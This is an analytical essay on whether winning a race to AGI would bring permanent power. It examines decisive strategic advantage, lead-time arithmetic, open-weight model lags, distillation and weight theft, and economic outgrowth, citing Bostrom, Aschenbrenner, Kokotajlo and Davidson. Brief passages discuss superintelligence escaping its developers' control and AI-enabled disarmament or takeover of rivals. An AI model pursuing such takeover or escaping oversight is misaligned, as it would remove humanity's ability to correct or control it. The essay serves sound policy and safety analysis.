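# Who would win a winner-take-all race to AGI, and whose values would steer the result

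## The argument from strength to winner to values

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Many politicians, company heads and researchers believe that whoever builds it first could gain lasting power over everyone else. They conclude that the winner's values would shape the future, so the right country, company or alliance needs to be strong enough to win. That conclusion depends on several claims about technology, economics and politics, which people who argue over the race seldom examine separately.

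Writers define AGI differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require it to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A few people think AGI has already arrived under loose definitions, while strict definitions come close to describing superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that such a system might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would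 outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that forecasts have since moved much earlier.

Transformative AI is defined by its impact on the economy and society, which must match or exceed that of the industrial revolution. A system that automated only scientific research might transform the economy without being general. A general system might change things slowly because, as sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite point out, even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

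Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. It matters because, for at least a decade, developers have fairly reliably improved performance by using more data and compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, whether or not those goals are good, so an aligned system in the hands of a tyrant would do what the tyrant intends.

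As of December 2026, three American companies build the strongest publicly available models: Anthropic with its Claude models, OpenAI with the GPT-6 series, and Google with Gemini. The leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, come from Chinese companies. Earlier in 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own companies are competing in the race, have both argued that democracies must get to AGI before authoritarian states do.

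### What "winning" can mean

Winning the race can mean reaching a capability first, which happens on a particular date, as the Moon landing did. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that advises the US Congress on China, had something like this in mind when he told Axios (2025) that the United States must be "the first mover" on AGI and drew a comparison with the Apollo programme.

Winning can also mean keeping a lead for years. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, says that the expectation of a first-mover advantage that is both "overwhelming and enduring" would drive an all-out race.

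It can also mean gaining control over what others can do. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "singleton" for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Either a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would count. Bostrom thought a singleton could plausibly come about if one agency gained a decisive lead in AI and used its technology to stop others from catching up.

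None of these steps guarantees the next. A country that reaches AGI first may not stay ahead. The essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing "Then what?" if the United States gets AGI a year or two before China and shows it off. In that scenario, other governments would know that it can be done, know more and more about how, and have every reason to copy or steal it before it is too late.

A country could also stay ahead for years without gaining control over anyone. CNAS notes that a state with AGI would gain wealth or influence only by using it to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that it might sometimes fail to do so. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that a lasting military win would require the leader to conquer its rival, wreck the rival's ability to do AI research and keep watch permanently, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force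 permanent submission. Control might even go to an actor that came second. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

The word "race" is also used more loosely. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five US-China races, including one to bring AI into the economy and one to shape the technology that the rest of the world adopts. These are real contests, but they have no defined end state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs one, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. In their reconstruction, the end state is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination. Without such an end state, they note, losing is much less frightening, since the loser may catch up.

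### Five premises

With control as the prize, the argument runs as follows.

1. A lead in AGI can become permanent power.
2. Economic and institutional strength decides who gets the lead.
3. So observers can identify the plausible winners.
4. Whoever wins controls the system.
5. The controller's values steer the system, and go on steering it.

On this argument, it matters a great deal which actor is strong enough to reach AGI first, and people who prefer one actor's values have a reason to make that actor stronger.

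*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides the argument differently. Its "dominance doctrine" mostly explains how premise 1 would work. On this view, AI systems take over AI research, so progress no longer depends on human experts. Better systems do better research, which widens the leader's advantage until even a small head start becomes impossible to close. The same systems design and run new weapons. At some point the leader can easily neutralise its opponents' defences and shut down every other AI programme. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who hold this view also assume that the operators of a superintelligence will be technically able to control it. This is premise 4, which usually goes unstated.

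Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, splits the case for an American race into four theses: that a decisive AI system is possible in principle, that it would be good for the United States to have it first, that the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is the country's best bet even if rivals react by racing too. The second and fourth go beyond the five premises, which concern who would win and what would follow, not whether anyone should race. Someone could accept all five premises and still think that American dominance would be bad, or that racing towards it would start a war.

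Each premise can fail while the others hold.

Premise 1 is that a lead can become permanent power. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects powerful AI and doubts only that it would give the leader a decisive advantage. On this view, if American labs achieve superintelligence, Chinese labs will probably follow closely, and the United States may lose its monopoly as it did with the atomic bomb. The strongest contestant would then still win, keep control of its system and choose that system's values, but it could not decide what systems others build.

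Even if the prize is real, premise 2 (that strength decides who gets the lead) fails if a weak actor wins it. In *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) reports his view that a successful project might be quite small if most of the necessary insights were already public and a small team could supply the rest. Something similar has happened on a smaller scale. Google developed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount.

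Even if strength decides the outcome, outsiders might be unable to name the likely winners, in which case premise 3 fails. They may not know which kind of strength will matter. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* claims world leadership for the United States in data centre construction, computing hardware and models, but also says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid. On that account, the United States has the advantage if chips are the scarce input, but China may have it if electricity is. It is also not obvious what sort of actor to look for. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two simultaneous races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A company could win the first race and then lose control of its AGI to its own government. Grace's guide also distinguishes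 the people who work on a project from the people who control it, and a list of leading laboratories identifies only the former.

Premise 4, that the winner controls the system, fails if nobody can control it. Amadori and colleagues group the people who expect this under an "extinction doctrine". These people largely agree with believers in dominance about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they think developers are not on track to learn how to control a superintelligence before building one. If they are right, the strongest contestant would build superintelligence first and lose everything to it. Grace raises a much less dramatic possibility, in which the winning company sells versions of its AI to many organisations, each modified to suit the buyer. The AI would in a sense have taken over the world, but it would be acting on behalf of much of society rather than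 its maker.

Premise 5 concerns values, and it can fail even where control holds, because an operator may be able to direct a system and switch it off without having chosen its leanings. Caleb Withers, a researcher commenting on the Action Plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), notes that language models' behaviour often emerges during training without any deliberate decision by the developer; a model may lean one way politically because the most useful training data does. Because the premise includes the words "go on steering it", it can also fail if the system stays obedient but the controller changes. Mateusz warns that decisive AI could concentrate power in a small ruling class, which might corrupt that class's values and erode the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

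Each of the five claims can fail separately, so confidence in the whole argument has to be lower than confidence in any one claim. If each claim were 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true would be about 59 percent (0.9^5). At 80 percent each, it would be about 33 percent.

### How the argument entered politics

In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might dictate the future. He treated the contestants as projects of uncertain size, and governments mainly as powers that might monitor them or take them over. Grace remarked at the time that few people believed one project would end up in such a position.

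Over the following years, American officials and executives talked about an AI race, but mostly in a sense that could have applied to any important industry. Mateusz traces the usage. In 2020, a House Committee on Armed Services report recommended winning "the AI race" with China. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". It remained unclear whether winning meant world domination or only a larger market share.

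That changed in 2024, largely because of two essays, by Mateusz's account. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, which includes a chapter arguing that the free world must prevail. He wrote that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when it lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would use powerful AI to secure military superiority and then offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries that supported the coalition.

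In November 2024 the argument reached Congress as a formal proposal. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. They defined AGI strictly, as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". They proposed to pursue it mostly through procurement, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a defence rating to give the supplies they need national priority. Mateusz relates that the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commissioners had cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to develop AGI for a decisive advantage.

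The executive branch adopted the language of a race as policy in July 2025. The White House opened its Action Plan by declaring the country to be in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and likened the task to winning the space race. It said that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and reap economic and military benefits, a slightly different prize from the Commission's. It also called for leading open models "founded on American values". Vivek Chilukuri, another of the CNAS commentators, saw a tension between proclaiming dominance and asking allies to build on American technology.

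The language has since spread across party lines and into the military. Arbel and Tokson quote the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer warning that a country that falls behind China on AI "will fall behind everywhere". They also quote Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth telling the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is competing in the race, called for measures that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. A month later President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote both men but do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

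## When a lead in AI becomes power over rivals

The argument's first premise is that a lead in AGI can become permanent power. Whether this is true depends on how big a lead an actor would need and whether rivals could copy the technology before the actor used it.

### What makes an advantage decisive

Bostrom set a very high bar for what he called a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). An actor's advantages must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", in the wording that Mateusz quotes. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo stresses in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that an actor could have a DSA and still not achieve domination, because it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck.

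Most advantages that people call dominance fall well short of this. A company with a market lead has more customers than its competitors but cannot stop them from building something better. A state with a military edge would win more battles, or win them with fewer losses, but its enemy can still hit back. A hegemon sets many of the rules that other states follow, but those states keep their armies and sometimes refuse. Mateusz argues that being "merely much more powerful" does not subdue a rival, and gives the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples. (Iraq is the weakest example, since the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein's government.) He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have violently repelled outsiders with stone-age technology. Any modern army could take the island, but nobody has found a way to impose their will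 on its people that they would consider morally acceptable, and nobody has much to gain by it.

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if the actor has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues developing its own. The same weapon can therefore be decisive for one actor and useless to another. A terrorist group, for example, might be willing to release a disease that killed 99 percent of humanity, while a democracy would not.

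The early nuclear age is the closest historical test. For some years after 1945, only the United States had atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and Pimpale recounts that several senior officers wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. Eisenhower objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The United States therefore lacked a decisive advantage by Pimpale's definition. It is hard to say whether it had one by Bostrom's, and commenters on Grace's reading guide disagreed. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

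### From better AI to disarmed rivals

Believers in dominance say the route to it starts when the leader's AI takes over AI research and extends the lead, a feedback loop usually called an intelligence explosion. Amadori and colleagues, in their account of this view, add that if chips or energy then hold research back, AI might help there too by designing faster chips and speeding up their production.

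In a pitch deck for investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic was raising money to train those models, so it had an obvious reason to say this.

Next, the leader sets its automated researchers to work on weapons. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, including hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's armed forces, swarms of autonomous drones and new weapons of mass destruction. He also expects robot factories to multiply until the leader can outproduce everyone, which is a separate, economic route to dominance. The last step is to shut down every other AI programme by force or threat. This would make the lead permanent, since rivals would otherwise eventually build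 the same systems.

Shutting down those programmes is difficult because the rivals that matter most have nuclear weapons. According to Pimpale, nuclear deterrence requires that the victim's leaders be able and willing to order retaliation, that enough of their weapons survive the first strike, and that the retaliation do damage the attacker cares about. To gain a decisive advantage, an attacker has to break at least one of these conditions. It might kill the leaders before they could give the order, destroy every missile and submarine, or build shelters and missile defences good enough to withstand the retaliation.

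Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate and sabotage them, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, because he thinks countermeasures could thwart such attacks and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues wonder whether people can usefully speculate about this, since we may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

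That comparison is a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the attack would work. The attacker would also have very little room for error. One criticism Pimpale collects is that a new weapon may fail the first time it is used in earnest, and if the attack missed a few submarines, the attacker could lose several cities. His other critics point out that new weapons take physical experiments, energy and slow work to fit into an existing military, and that even a cleverer designer can't skip any of these entirely.

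### The arithmetic of lead time

People who think a short lead could be enough usually rely on a simple calculation. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of another and both progress at the same pace. The leader automates its research and starts to move ten times as fast. Three months later, the follower reaches the same point and gets the same speed-up. By then, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. Since both now move at the new speed, the follower is still three months behind, but the gap between their technologies is ten times as large.

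More generally, the gap equals the calendar lead multiplied by the speed-up.

| Calendar lead | At 10 times the old speed | At 30 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years of progress | 7.5 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 90 years | 300 years |

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War roughly follows from his assumptions. He estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years at the earlier pace.

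In the same 2024 chapter, he made the stronger claim that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Faster research alone would turn three months into 20 years of progress only if it ran 80 times as fast as before. But Aschenbrenner also argues that a few months might separate AI that is about as good as people from AI that is far better, and he thinks the better systems might be enough for a decisive advantage even before anyone had deployed them widely. They might shut down older militaries by hacking, for example, or guide a fairly small number of drones that threatened every enemy leader with instant death. This argument depends on whether one or two particular attacks would work, rather than on decades of accumulated technology, and Aschenbrenner says only that this is plausible.

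The calculation also assumes that weapons development speeds up as much as AI research. If AI research ran ten times as fast but weapons development only twice as fast, because people still had to build and test the hardware, a three-month lead would equal six months of weapons development at the old pace. The gap can also shrink again if the easy discoveries run out and both laboratories fall back to the old pace, because the follower's three-month delay would then equal only three months of progress.

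### Whether gradual progress could be enough

The calculation above assumes that the leader speeds up suddenly and alone. Many people expect AI to spread through the economy more gradually, as earlier technologies did. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's guide, argued that a small group with a technological advantage will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He thought a jump of that size was conceivable but unlikely.

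In 2019 Kokotajlo tried to show that a decisive advantage was possible. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Since industrialisation began, he argued, a technological lead of 30 years has probably been enough for one power to dominate the rest. At the faster pace, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Technology projects quite often have leads of that length. So a project that started with such a lead and kept it for a few years could become able to take over.

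Kokotajlo argued that nobody took over during the Industrial Revolution because spies and copyists had decades to work in and an entire economy to steal from. In a fast AI transition they would have a few years at most, and one well-guarded company might hold all the important ideas. People would still leak and steal at roughly the speed they do now, while the leader's research would run far faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans did. If research ran ten times faster, a four-year delay would amount to 40 years of progress at the normal pace.

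Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument because he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, by the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks, and by the time the follower needs to get them. When everybody speeds up, the follower needs less time to get the same number of ideas. If a field makes ten discoveries a year and the leader has kept 30 to itself, the leader is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 discoveries a year and the leader still has 30 secrets, its lead shrinks to less than four months, and it would need 300 secrets to stay three years ahead.

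Kokotajlo compared two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds behind is still three seconds behind at the top. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars, the time between them falls sharply. The same would happen in AI if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas came from public research. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such an acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. He told a commenter that the corrected argument pointed to "something close to the opposite conclusion".

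A laboratory pulls away from the others if its own secret systems speed up its research, but its secrets go stale if it is speeding up mostly because the whole field is. Kokotajlo guessed that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research when a transition of several years began, but he did not derive the figure. He still thought such an advantage was more likely with AI than in earlier technological revolutions, because leaks would not speed up as much as research would. He was unsure whether this outweighed the shrinking of leads.

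The size of the leader also matters. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily", but he had doubts about companies. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight the American government if it could gain control of it through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery".

### How long leads last now

So far, diffusion (the spread of a technology from those who had it first) has kept leads in AI short. Much of the evidence comes from open-weight models, since each release puts a capability within rivals' reach. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each open one, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1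 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The size of the lag depends on the date of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when it was 52 days behind (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

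These lags are similar to older ones. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. If leads had already begun to compound, as Anthropic told investors they would, lags should be getting longer. Raschka's data show no clear trend, though a handful of releases is weak evidence.

Other measures put open models further behind. Cyber capabilities matter particularly here because hacking is one way a leader might disarm its rivals. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models for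 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

A model that is half a year behind can still do serious damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled test GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. This is a problem for a leader that hopes to disarm its rivals, because a rival does not need to catch up to retaliate.

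Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), found a lag of four to six months on tests whose data is public and eight to ten months on private ones. Some developers may tune their models to the public tests, which would make followers look closer than they are. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates a lag of about 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, gives a range of 6 to 18 months in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*.

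Leads among the big American laboratories can be shorter still. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. About a week later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Google was further back. Its Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February, according to an earlier *Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Argon's score was eight points below the November record. Epoch AI's four-month estimate for open models is based on an average gap of the same size.

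These comparisons all use publicly available models. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had waited four months to release Fable 5.1, and Moonshot had released Kimi as soon as it was ready, Kimi's real lag would be about seven months instead of three. Outsiders do not know how long either company waited.

### Distillation and theft

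Followers keep up partly because leaders sell their products. In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a stronger model and trains its own model on them. The developer's model can pick up abilities that the leader spent a lot of money to develop, even if the developer never sees the leader's code or weights.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). The practice is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

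Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen their lead considerably by finding a way to block distillation, but they would gain much less time if the Chinese companies owe more to their own research.

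Stealing a model's weights is more drastic, because the thief gets the finished model and can run it at once. In 2024, Aschenbrenner worried about this and about the theft of training methods. He expected American methods to become as valuable as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and he thought security at the laboratories was so poor that China could trivially infiltrate them. He thought stolen weights would be worse, because a government that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the Americans if it took fewer precautions.

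This weakens Kokotajlo's point about the speed of spying. Spies who steal ideas one at a time will fall behind a laboratory that produces them ten times as fast, but they only have to steal the system that produces the ideas once, provided their government has enough chips to run it. Bostrom seems to have been less worried about copying. A commenter on Grace's guide took him to be arguing that a group with access to a rival's code might still need months to change its approach, and asked why the group could not just run the code. Another commenter suggested that the code might be written for different hardware, or that the group might take a while to accept that its own technology was not going to win.

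### Once research is automated

Today's lags come from a period in which companies sell most of their best work within months. Automated research would give a leader a reason to stop selling, because a model that speeds up its owner's research may be worth more inside the company than on the market, and rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query. But a company that sells nothing has less to spend on research. Kokotajlo counters that a known leader attracts talent and investment more easily, and that large companies often lobby for regulations that slow their competitors down.

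A lag of the same length could matter more if AI progress sped up. At ten times today's speed, Raschka's 93 days would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's speed, far less than the gap in the Gulf War. At 100 times, they would equal about 25 years, which is comparable to that gap. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom similarly argued that a project that begins improving rapidly just after the leader could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

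Whether anything like a hundredfold speed-up is possible therefore matters more than whether the lag is three months or six. Pimpale doubts that such a speed-up would happen abruptly. Language models need long training runs, so he expects the step from human-level AI to strong superintelligence to take months or years, with several projects making it at the same time and none far ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite others who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

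The leader would also have to use its advantage before it faded. Three months is very little time to build thousands of interceptors or a huge force of drones, however good the designs, unless robots had already made construction much faster. Software doesn't need factories, so a lead of a few months is most dangerous if hacking alone could stop a nuclear state from retaliating. The people who know most about whether it could are those who guard the weapons, and they have good reason to keep it secret.

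## Outgrowing everyone else without a fight

A country might also come to dominate the world by getting far richer than everyone else, without having to disarm its rivals or break any international rules. Tom Davidson, who studies advanced AI at the research group Forethought, asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. He tentatively concludes that the United States or China probably could, but only with a determined effort to keep its technology from spreading.

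### Why faster growth widens a lead

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, or by a fairly steady percentage each year. If two countries both grow at 3 percent, the larger one adds more dollars every year, but the ratio between them stays the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

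Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country can already spend its extra output on machines, but it can't quickly turn that output into more workers. With AGI, it could spend the output on AI systems and robots that do the work, and they would produce more output to spend on still more of them. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger, so a large economy would grow faster than a small one.

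A simple equation with this property is dY/dt = Y², where Y is a country's output. The growth rate, (dY/dt)/Y, equals Y, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The solution is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − Y₀t), where Y₀ is initial output. Suppose the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.9.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 53% |
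| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 92% |

The follower takes the same path as the leader, 0.11 units of time later, and reaches 100 at t = 1.10. Their shares change little for most of the period and shift dramatically only near the end, when the leader grows a great deal in 0.11 units of time.

Under the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite at t = 1, which is impossible in a real economy. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies equations of this type for AI capabilities and takes the infinite point as a sign that the equation must stop being accurate some time before then. He also shows that growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity at a fixed time. For example, if dA/dt = A log A, A stays finite, but after three units of time a contestant who started at 10 would have an A about eight times as large as one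 who started at 9.

So the leader needs very fast but not infinite growth. Davidson imagines a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's. At 3 percent growth, this puts it 14 years ahead. If both countries later speed up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead will amount to seven doublings. The leader's economy will be 128 times as large as its rival's and produce over 99 percent of their combined output.

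Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much, as Davidson acknowledges. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) sets out the dispute. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that if tasks depend on one another, the tasks that improve slowest will hold the economy back, however good AI becomes at the rest. Davidson and several colleagues have answered with a model in which growth can explode despite these bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The leader's chance of outgrowing the world therefore depends partly on how long it takes to automate the last few tasks.

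### More than half of the world's output

In this argument, a larger economy grows faster because it has more to reinvest. But countries trade, so growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every country had the same AI and all the other countries traded among themselves, together they would outgrow the United States.

Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind, and he thinks a country that led on AI might reach that share. Britain offers a precedent for a large rise, since its share of world output grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 percent. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined, and multiplying that ratio by eight would give the United States about 72 percent of world output. The same calculation gives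 China two thirds. This is only an analogy, and Britain's rise took four centuries.

An alliance might not need such a rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent of world output. The bloc would lose this thin majority if any member left.

No country or bloc makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country that had to reinvent them would lose years. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy was doubling every year it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get trade terms that preserved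 its lead.

A bloc that outgrew everyone else might then split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom band together and outgrow the other 49. 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that the risk is lower for a single country because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

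### How fast others could copy

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than he takes any of these objections. During the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technologies. Kokotajlo (2019) recounts in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that Britain passed laws during the Industrial Revolution to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints and expertise out anyway.

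The leader's own companies would do much to spread its technology to other countries. American AI might design excellent robots, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American companies to compete to sell their AI abroad. A German company might use it to learn to build robots in its existing factory, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany too. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid some very profitable sales, and American companies might lose the customers to Chinese ones. Davidson can imagine an American-led alliance trying this against authoritarian countries, or a small group trying it after seizing power in the United States, but he doesn't know whether it would work.

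Kokotajlo thinks outgrowing everyone else would be much easier. He told Davidson that his point about slow spies also applied to products sold openly. If the leader's research ran at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers would need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also stop, because AI systems rather than employees would hold the secrets. Davidson answered that the imitators would have AI too. He saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator starts with extra clues.

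Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might go almost 100 times faster if Germany, France and Brazil had superintelligence of their own, but he was thinking of a leader that had it alone for at least a few months. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead in a very fast intelligence explosion might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each smarter and thinking four times as fast. German companies with older AI could then be too slow to catch up.

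They still disagree about what would happen next. Davidson expects improvements in AI software to run into limits, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If filling the world with robots and new factories then took many years, the followers would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expects the software improvements and the industrial buildout to overlap, so that the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity when the others caught up in software.

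Much therefore depends on how fast robots and factories can build more of themselves. Davidson estimates that, just after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, a leader with a six-month head start could expand its industry by only about 40 percent in that time. If capital doubled every month, the leader could expand its industry 64-fold.

Davidson applies similar arithmetic to a single company. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company with a monopoly on frontier AI that started with $1 trillion of robots and factories would need nine doublings to overtake everyone else, or one a month if its monopoly lasted another nine months. Davidson at first thought this unlikely. He later found it more plausible, because the company might have far better AI than the first AGI by the time it needed to double that fast, but he would still bet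 against it. The company would also have to deal with suppliers such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait for a second AI company to catch up.

### From a large economy to lasting power

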